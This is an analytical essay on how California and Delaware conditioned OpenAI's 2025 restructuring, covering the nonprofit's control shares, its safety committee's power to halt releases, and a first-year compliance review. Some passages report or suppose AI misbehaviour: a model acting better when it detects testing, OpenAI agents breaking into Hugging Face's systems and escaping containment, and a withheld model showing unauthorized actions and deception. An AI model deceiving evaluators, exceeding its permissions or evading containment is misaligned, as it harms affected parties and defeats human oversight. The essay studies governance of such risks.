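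The attorneys general connected these concerns to their review of OpenAI's corporate structure through the company's mission. They reminded the board that the recapitalization plan "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). They argued that to fulfill its mission of benefiting humanity, OpenAI must first have adequate safeguards against harming people. In a separate statement, Bonta said more bluntly, "Humanity includes children" (Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*). The attorneys general therefore held that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

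This claim would have been hard to win in court. OpenAI could have argued that a mission to benefit humanity also covers the 500 million people it said were using ChatGPT, and that a board has to weigh those benefits against the risks. The evidence about the two deaths came from news reports and an untested lawsuit. But Bonta and Jennings did not have to persuade a judge in September, because they only had to leave OpenAI unsure whether they would object to a deal it badly wanted to close.

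The letter also addressed AI safety beyond chatbots and children. Bonta and Jennings wrote that OpenAI and the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety in developing and deploying AI products. They wanted safety to be "a governing force in the future of this powerful technology", according to WJBC. The wording is vague, but it covers how a company builds and tests its models, which the August letter from 44 attorneys general had not mentioned.

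Taylor replied that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns. He pointed to planned parental controls and alerts for parents whose child was in acute distress. OpenAI had announced those measures on September 2, three days before the letter and a week after the Raine family sued, so the letter can't have prompted them. The lawsuit is a more likely cause, and the meeting in Wilmington that week may have added to the pressure.

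By late September, Bonta was sounding more positive about OpenAI's approach. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he noted OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to improve ChatGPT, and identifies that incentive as the pending review. The other companies that had received the August letter faced no such review. On October 27, OpenAI signed its agreement with California and announced further changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis.

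### The decisions of October 2025

OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The memorandum is dated October 27, and Jennings announced Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. Both offices had been negotiating with OpenAI since well before the formal notice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign Hedley helped organize against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

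Bonta described a "robust investigation" of the original and revised plans over a year and a half, including "extensive negotiations" with OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He said that, as a result, OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety, and stay in California.

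OpenAI's commitment to stay in California has little to do with charity or AI safety. It may help Bonta's successors supervise the company, but it also protects jobs and tax revenue, which suggests that the state's economic interests played a part in the bargain. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. That seems inconsistent with what executives had reportedly told the *Wall Street Journal*.

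Obsolete argues more broadly that the restructuring should have been a legal question but became a political one. Legal experts had told its author that OpenAI should have to prove that the change would advance its mission. Bonta and Jennings are both elected, and OpenAI had many lobbyists with deep ties to California politics. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers emphasized the company's work with California universities and nonprofits, and an advisory commission that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. This doesn't prove that politics decided the outcome, since an attorney general could also have preferred enforceable promises to a lawsuit with an uncertain result against a well-funded opponent.

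### Who changed OpenAI's plan

Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, says OpenAI reversed course in May "after engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Altman similarly told employees that the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with" the two offices (Fortune (2025)). In October Taylor added that OpenAI had "made several changes as a result of those discussions", according to Fortune.

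This agreement is useful evidence, but neither side was neutral. Elected officials like to take credit for results, and OpenAI had good reason to flatter both offices because in May it still needed their consent. It also had reason to deny Musk any credit while he was suing. Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, a claim that Fortune (2025) openly disbelieved.

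Campaigners tell the story differently. The title of Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, credits the state's intervention to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. The dates make it hard to credit the April 2025 campaigns with bringing California in. Bonta's year and a half would put the start of his investigation in the spring of 2024, and his office was certainly talking to OpenAI by that November. Public Citizen has a better claim to have influenced the start, since it began writing to the state soon after Altman's firing. The April campaigns may still have affected the investigation's outcome, since OpenAI reversed itself less than a month after the petition.

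The blog post *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's reference to the attorneys general tacitly admitted that the original plan was illegal. That goes further than the evidence. No court ruled on the plan, and OpenAI could have dropped it because one of the two states might sue, even if it thought the plan was legal.

The attorneys general were probably the main reason that the nonprofit kept control. Civic groups and former employees could not easily block the deal themselves, so they mostly had to rely on persuading the two offices. Musk had sued, but his standing was in doubt. Microsoft could withhold its consent, but it was bargaining over its own stake and its access to OpenAI's technology. Only Bonta and Jennings had both a clear power to sue and a duty to protect the nonprofit's mission. Because the talks before May were private, outsiders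 can't tell whether either of them made nonprofit control an explicit condition.

Critics wanted more than control of the business, and they mostly lost on the financial terms. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits, and Obsolete calls the result "an enormous loss" for the public if the company becomes extremely valuable. Public Citizen had asked the attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit (Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*). It also wanted any payment to go to a new, independent charity, but the shares went to the existing nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

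Even the control the nonprofit kept was weaker than it looked, because the directors who could fire the PBC's board were mostly members of that board themselves. At the time of the October decisions, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who served only on the nonprofit's.

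## The conditions on OpenAI and the powers of its safety committee

Kolter also chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures or halt a model's release. Bonta and Jennings both made these powers a condition of allowing the recapitalization. This was the closest attorneys general came in 2025 to governing how a developer decides whether a frontier model is safe to release, though neither attorney general shares the committee's power to halt one.

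### Two documents with nearly the same terms

The California memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end without the other's written consent. In the Delaware statement, Jennings says she does not object, on condition that OpenAI keeps a list of commitments. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, said a week later in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, that he thought either attorney general could sue if OpenAI broke the terms.

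Most of the terms appear in both documents. The table follows the paragraph numbers that Not For Private Gain matched up.

| What OpenAI agreed to | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | 1 | None |
| Carry out the nonprofit's charitable purpose, with assets in California | 6 | None |
| Keep the Foundation in control through special shares | 2, 7 | 1, 5 |
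| Give the company the nonprofit's mission, publish the OpenAI Charter and hold the nonprofit's directors to their duties | 3–5 | 2–4 |
| Decide safety questions by the mission alone | 8 | 6 |
| Keep the safety committee in the nonprofit, with a separate chair and the power to halt releases | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10 |
| Lend the nonprofit staff and technology from the company, free of charge | 13 | 11 |
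| Have a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and a majority of independent directors at the company | 14–15 | 12–13 |
| Keep conflict-of-interest policies, report to the public every year and meet the states regularly | 16–18 | 14–16 |
| Give notice of major changes, pay for the states' experts and train directors | 19–21 | 17–19 |

Only Bonta obtained a promise about headquarters, and even that gives way if the mission or the directors' legal duties require a move.

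The states also worded one requirement differently. Both gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Bonta's version calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit, which, read strictly, means that someone already on both boards must leave the company's. The Delaware Department of Justice announced a requirement for at least two such directors, counting Kolter, so a newcomer would satisfy it. OpenAI's *Our structure* follows the California wording, describing a second Foundation director who will leave the company's board and, like Kolter, attend its meetings without a vote.

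Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The directors' duties come from Delaware law, so a San Francisco judge might have to apply that law to decide whether the directors had met them. Jennings can enforce those duties as Delaware's regulator of charities, and such a case would normally go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialize in corporate disputes.

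Both states also wanted the company to follow the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign pointed out that OpenAI had not put the promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, which it would have to do to legally bind the company. In California's version, the company agrees only to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use.

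### Control through Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through Class N shares, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate allows shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Investors could in theory remove a director who they thought took the mission too seriously.

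The shareholdings at the closing made removal difficult. The Foundation held 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent, which left 47 percent for everyone else. If the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. A removal would also need Microsoft's support, because the other holders fell well short of two-thirds. The Foundation's protection will weaken if its percentage falls as the company issues new shares.

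Choosing directors gives the Foundation only indirect control over the company. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed the business and could order it to do almost anything. Now the Foundation can intervene in particular decisions only on safety and security, or where a corporate change needs its approval. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz wished the Foundation could also hire and fire the chief executive directly.

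### The mission-only rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission. OpenAI Group's directors can still do that on most business, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. They must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice. OpenAI wrote this rule into the company's certificate.

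Suppose that postponing a model would cost the company $1 billion. Directors could consider a loss of that size when choosing where to build a data center, but must ignore it when deciding whether the model is safe to release. They can still oppose a delay if their reasons concern the mission. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals and that a delay would let one of them take the lead. The rule allows this argument, even if it leads to the same decision as a concern for revenue.

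The rule also depends on what counts as a safety question, which neither state defined precisely. The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted by Mowshowitz, warned that OpenAI might classify partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. But the rule covers "all actions and decisions" of the safety committee's members acting in that role, and Whitmer thought it at least arguable that the committee can decide what falls within its remit. If he is right, the committee could bring a release date under the rule by choosing to consider it. Political lobbying would be harder to bring in, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover it.

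### What the committee can do

The committee had four members when the states published their terms. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described his role on the committee as one of the most important in the tech industry for anyone who thinks AI poses grave risks. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

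The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. They are the levels of dangerous capability, in areas such as biology and hacking, at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

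The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds matters because a threshold covers only dangers that someone has anticipated. A model might deceive the people testing it even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon or hack a computer. The committee can act on evidence of such deception without waiting for OpenAI to rewrite its framework.

Because the committee belongs to the Foundation and a separate corporation builds the models, the two states also required a contract between the Foundation and the company. The contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could enforce a legal obligation rather than rely mainly on its power to replace the company's directors.

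It is hard for outsiders to judge how strong that right is. OpenAI promised to give the contract to Bonta's office but was not required to publish it. According to the memorandum, the right must match "current practice" before the recapitalization, and the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published either. The public terms do not specify whether the company must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee objects.

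Kolter, the committee's chair, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all of its board and committee meetings. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. He therefore knows roughly what the directors know without owing a duty to the company's shareholders. But the committee's other three members sat on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and they could overrule him if the committee decides by majority vote.

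The strongest committee power that the states named is halting a release. Because the committee oversees development, it may also be able to stop a training run or an internal test, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, guessed that it could, but neither state said so explicitly. This matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026.

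The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but nothing in the states' terms lets it stop Microsoft from doing so. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The new agreement with Microsoft refers to safety guardrails, but Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI was safe after licensing it to a company it did not control.

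### What the states get to see

Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Delaware's terms also provide for regular meetings. Whitmer regarded this schedule as a minimum, because OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more meetings.

The memorandum does not list the safety committee among the participants in these meetings, so they can take place without it. OpenAI also has no specific duty to tell Bonta when the committee objects to a release, so he has to know to ask. He can do so when the two sides set an agenda, because OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations.

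The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares in any material respect
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Delaware has a matching notice term, except for the part about the headquarters. Bonta's office can hire experts to review a proposed change at the Foundation's expense. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the notice period.

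The 21 days' notice gives a state time to object or prepare a lawsuit, but no power to veto. The notice and the paid experts cover only corporate changes, so if Bonta wanted specialists to examine a dangerous model, his office would have to find the money elsewhere. The Foundation must notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

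### When the committee objects to a release

Suppose OpenAI's staff finish testing a new model and find it below every threshold that would call for stronger safeguards. Managers brief the committee on the results, as The Decoder reported they already did for major releases when OpenAI reorganized the committee in 2024. The members notice in the test reports that the model sometimes behaved better when it appeared to detect that it was being tested. They tell the company to delay the model's release for a month of outside testing.

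The committee may act even when a model meets every threshold, so the company cannot object that the model passed. The company's directors cannot use lost sales as an objection either. They can dispute the evidence, argue that a delay would harm the mission, or offer another safeguard, such as releasing the model only to vetted users at first. If the committee still insists, the company has to arrange the tests or keep the model off the market.

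If OpenAI released the model anyway, it would break its contract with the Foundation, which could then sue the company or replace its directors. But the Foundation's board might be reluctant, since almost all its members also sat on the company's board and might have approved the release. Without waiting for the Foundation, Bonta could argue in court in San Francisco that OpenAI had promised the committee this power and then ignored it. The case would be relatively simple, because the judge could rule on the broken promise without deciding how dangerous the model was.

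The Foundation's board could get around the objection more quietly by replacing the members who made it. The committee's formal authority would stay the same, so the memorandum would not clearly require notice to the state. Directors who did this to protect revenue would violate their duty to the mission, but an attorney general would have to find out about the replacements and then prove the directors' motive.

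### When the committee stays silent

Now suppose the committee sees the same reports and raises no objection or, if the contract requires its approval, approves the model without looking closely. OpenAI releases the model, and an attorney general who hears about the test results thinks the committee made a serious mistake.

Neither Bonta nor Jennings can order OpenAI to withdraw the model. Not For Private Gain had warned them in May 2025 that their authority to protect the charity's mission extended only as far as the nonprofit board's. They supervise the directors, who supervise the company, and both the directors and the company have discretion in how they act.

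According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They can call an extra meeting, ask for the test results and use investigative subpoenas to get records of the committee's discussions. They can also tell OpenAI that they are considering a lawsuit, which might be enough to make the company pause. If it is not, they can sue the Foundation's directors for failing in their duty to the mission and ask a judge to stop the release.

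That case would be much harder to win than one in which OpenAI had defied the committee. OpenAI promised that the committee would have the power to halt a release, and choosing not to use that power does not break the promise. The state would have to show that the members put money first or failed to take proper care. Courts generally defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, even when their decision turns out badly. If the members had read the reports, questioned the staff and concluded that the model was safe, they would probably win. The state would have a stronger case if they had never opened the reports, or if their notes discussed the effect of a delay on the share price.

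Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require important safety decisions to be recorded in writing at the time they were made. Without such records, a state might be unable to tell a careful judgment from an automatic approval.

The state would also have little time to persuade a judge, because it might learn about the release only when the public does, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. Wiblin suggested that courts might find it easier to judge the company's oversight after something had gone wrong. Whitmer answered that judges regularly handle disputes over complicated technology. Both may be right, but suing after a catastrophe is a poor safeguard against one.

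The memorandum OpenAI signed leaves both sides' rights in other litigation unchanged, so the states could still bring an ordinary consumer protection case against the company if its model harmed users.

Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation's directors on the company's behalf for neglecting its mission, and Whitmer thought the mission-only rule made such a suit more likely to succeed. But while OpenAI remains private, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of its shares, worth about $10 billion at the time of the recapitalization. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission this way.

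### Criticisms at signing

Even some of the deal's harshest critics liked the safety terms. Mowshowitz, who called the financial side a theft, was "reasonably happy" with the Foundation's control rights and thought they had "real teeth". Most of the criticism of those terms was about whether anyone would use them.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023, but then took him back. Page Hedley objected to the overlap between the two boards, according to Obsolete.

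OpenAI's defense is that shared directors prevent "fragmented governance". Whitmer accepted that corporate families often have overlapping boards and that the arrangement could work if directors took their separate duties seriously, but he would have preferred roughly the reverse, with only about two people on both boards. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, pointed out that the Foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. That duty is a good safeguard against flagrant misconduct, but a weaker one against directors who honestly come to see the company's success and the mission as the same thing. The states also required directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

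Some directors also had business interests in OpenAI. D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. OpenAI's board decides which of its members count as independent, and Obsolete judged that four of the eight plausibly did not qualify. In the board's favor, experienced technology executives often have such ties, and companies normally manage them by having directors disclose a conflict and step aside from the decision. The memorandum also requires more of an independent director than not being an employee. The director must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, and the attorneys general could challenge how the board interprets that standard.

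The Foundation has its own financial interest, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain feared that this would encourage the committee to favor speed over caution. The mission-only rule should exclude that motive, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder. But the rule is hard to enforce when directors can give another reason for the same decision.

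Whitmer's most practical worry was staffing: he thought leaving the work to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be a serious failure, given the company's size and how fast it develops models. The strongest answer is paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which requires the company to lend the Foundation the employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore demand its own tests on OpenAI's computers. But borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers and might hesitate to recommend stopping its most valuable product.

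The states made the committee's power harder to remove, though critics could also say that they won little that was new. The committee could already delay a release together with the full board when OpenAI reorganized it in 2024, according to The Decoder, and the memorandum describes the power to halt models as one that the committee "has and will continue to have". But OpenAI had created the committee by its own decision and could have moved it into the company or abolished it. To take away the committee's power now, it would have to break its agreements with two states or persuade them to change the terms. That is a real gain, particularly since OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit with no role in AI safety.

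Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, objected to the entire deal. "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The review had lasted more than a year, which makes "hastily" hard to justify. He was partly right on the legal point, because the memorandum binds only the state and OpenAI and could not settle Musk's lawsuit.

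The most serious weakness in the text may be that the Foundation's board can choose to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. Without the shares, the Foundation would lose its guaranteed power to appoint directors and its veto over changes to the company's mission. The best reply is that directors could give up the shares only if they believed doing so served the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them in court. Giving up the shares would probably also count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice.

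Those 21 days might be the state's last good opportunity to act. The Foundation has to give notice before it consents to a change, but the company might no longer need that consent once the Foundation had given up the shares. As the memorandum is worded, the company could then try to rewrite its mission without triggering another notice.

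## The first year under the conditions

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, so the one-year deadlines in the state terms fell in late October 2026. In early September, Not For Private Gain compared the public record with 20 of OpenAI's commitments and gave a verdict on each.

| Verdict, September 2026 | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Headquarters in California; control through Class N shares; the mission; publication of the Charter; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
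| Presumed compliant | Directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's approval of major corporate changes; the committee's approval right; the chair's separate role; meetings with the states; notice of major changes; directors' training |
| Partially compliant | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | Governance and conflict-of-interest policies, and the company's board committees |
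| Potentially noncompliant | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the annual public report |

Although the campaign had fought the restructuring, it found no definite breach. But "presumed compliant" means only that outsiders had seen no evidence to the contrary. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and there is no public information about how often its executives meet the states.

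### Changes to the boards

At the time of the deal, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The appointments raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine. The states had set no limit on that number, so the appointments broke no term, but OpenAI still lacked a second director who served only the nonprofit.

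On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF, the training method that attorneys general had linked to sycophancy. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates frontier models. He kept his federal role but agreed to take no part in the center's model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI.

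In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a new director with expertise in the nonprofit's safety role, and Christiano clearly has that expertise. He has also openly criticized the AI industry, including OpenAI, saying it was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

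The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, which would have satisfied neither state, but the Foundation's own announcement is the better evidence.

With his appointment, the Foundation now has two directors, counting Kolter, who are not on the company's board. This meets the requirement as the Delaware Department of Justice announced it.

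Whether it meets California's depends on what "current" means in "at least one current NFP director". If it means a director at the time OpenAI signed, Christiano would not count, and one of the seven shared directors had to leave the company's board. None had done so by September. If it means a director at the time of the deadline, Christiano counts.

The strict reading gives the word "current" some purpose and matches OpenAI's own account of its structure. The looser reading fits Delaware's version and the term's evident aim, which was to have another director with no duty to shareholders. A judge would probably prefer the looser reading, but OpenAI's compliance with the California term is less certain than its compliance with Delaware's.

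The choice of reading affects the balance of the board. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors, or 18 percent, serve only the nonprofit, up from 12.5 percent at the time of the deal. If one of the original directors had left the company's board and nobody had joined, the figure would have been two of eight, or 25 percent. On the safety committee, shared directors still outnumber Christiano and Kolter by three to two if Christiano's arrival is the only change since the deal.

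### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

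This testimony was sworn, but it came from the person responsible for the committee's work. It shows that the committee has used its power to delay releases. The dates of the two delays and the reasons for them are not public, and since the committee could already delay releases in 2024, either delay may have come before the states imposed their terms. There is no public example of the committee permanently stopping a release.

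On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorized behavior. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones.

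OpenAI attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns, and it is not publicly known whether the committee was involved. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. If OpenAI's staff stopped the model before it reached the committee, the episode is evidence of the company's own caution, though staff may have been more careful because they expected the committee to review the model.

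Even less is known about the committee's role before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures, dating back to May, to contain the agents.

The campaign cited the attack when it judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule. The suspicion is reasonable, but the attack doesn't prove a breach, because the rule governs what the company's directors may consider, and directors can make a terrible decision without thinking about money. A state would need records showing that the directors knew of the danger and based their decision on commercial interests. It is also possible that employees made the crucial decisions without the directors' knowledge. In that case the rule might not have applied,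 because it binds the board and doesn't cover engineers deciding whether to resume a test.

California's lawsuit over the attack names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not breach of the memorandum. One practical reason may be that Bonta is seeking civil penalties and an injunction, while the memorandum sets no penalties. He also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators. If true, this could raise a separate question under the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. Delaware had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI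 following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

### Staff and money for oversight

Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but the committee has no publicly known staff or budget. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, and that the announced hires were for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September.

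In March the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the recapitalization had given the Foundation access to "significant resources". It chose to fund work on life sciences, jobs, communities and AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with AI's risks.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, and the researchers do work at the company. But his description was odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

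An understaffed committee would not necessarily put OpenAI in breach. The company would clearly break its promise to lend the Foundation staff if the Foundation asked for safety analysts and the company refused. There is no public sign that the Foundation has asked. If it has not, the fault may lie with the Foundation's directors, and a state would have to argue that they had neglected their general duty of care.

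### The annual report and the stock offering

The company must publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. None had appeared by early September, and there is no clear sign of one since. If OpenAI has not published a report, this is the failure most likely to count as an outright breach, because a state could prove it without examining anyone's motives. OpenAI's best defense would be that the memorandum gives no date for the first report, which is a weak argument more than thirteen months after the deal. Even if a court rejected that defense, it might only order OpenAI to publish a report.

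Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the committee had used its powers, and how the company would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. The states required none of these details, so OpenAI could satisfy the wording of the conditions with a general account of how ChatGPT helps people.

The terms also barely address a stock offering. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, and its finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Neither state listed an offering among the events that require advance notice. OpenAI would have to give 21 days' notice only if the offering involved a listed change, such as a charter amendment that weakened the Class N shares. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no such change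 and no amendment to the company's charter.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has discussed the offering with either office. The company would have difficulty arguing that such a large plan fell outside the information it must give Bonta's office for their regular meetings.

Selling new shares can weaken the Foundation's position even if the charter stays the same. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors spent all of that money on new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent, by Not For Private Gain's estimate. To remove a company director the Foundation supported, other shareholders would then need about 86 percent of the shares the Foundation does not hold, compared with 90 percent at the time of the deal. A public offering of new shares would lower that threshold further.

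### The critics' report card

Around the first anniversary, campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May about OpenAI's board published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". They accepted that Christiano's appointment satisfied the memorandum but said it came "at the last minute", although OpenAI had seven weeks left. The Foundation said that his appointment built on the governance structure agreed with the states, and that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

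The *Report Card* is an advocacy document, and its claims vary in quality. For example, it wrongly says the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the safety committee. The memorandum requires the company to meet the Foundation's reasonable needs and sets no minimum for the committee.

The campaigners also accused OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring, citing a February 2026 *Fortune* article about the removal of "safely" from the mission statement. But a company can describe its mission in many places, and the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice protects the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, found no public change to the mission since the deal and marked OpenAI compliant. Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe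 development and distribution" of AGI.

OpenAI's wording of its mission is still worth watching because directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when its legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Someone who took the shorter version literally might see any delay in building AGI as a failure.

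**The safety teams.** The *Report Card* claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Its source is a careers website, and a fuller account by the campaigners spreads the closures over about two years. OpenAI closed two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of their research. He also described the Preparedness team as still at work in May 2026. The campaigners claim that OpenAI closed it before the July attack, which would have to have happened in the weeks between.

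Neither state's document requires the company to keep particular safety teams. Closing a team could matter if it left the committee without information it needed, but a state would have to show that it did.

The campaigners' evidence on conflicts of interest is better because much of it comes from documents disclosed in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares in Cerebras. According to a court filing, Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees stock offerings, to look into his dealings.

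The states did not forbid such contracts, but they required policies on conflicts of interest and a majority of independent directors on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the board's nine members as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If every such tie disqualified a director, only three would be independent, and OpenAI would be in breach. But the memorandum lets the board decide which of its members are independent, so a state would have to show that the board's decision was unreasonable.

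### Safety promises outside the state terms

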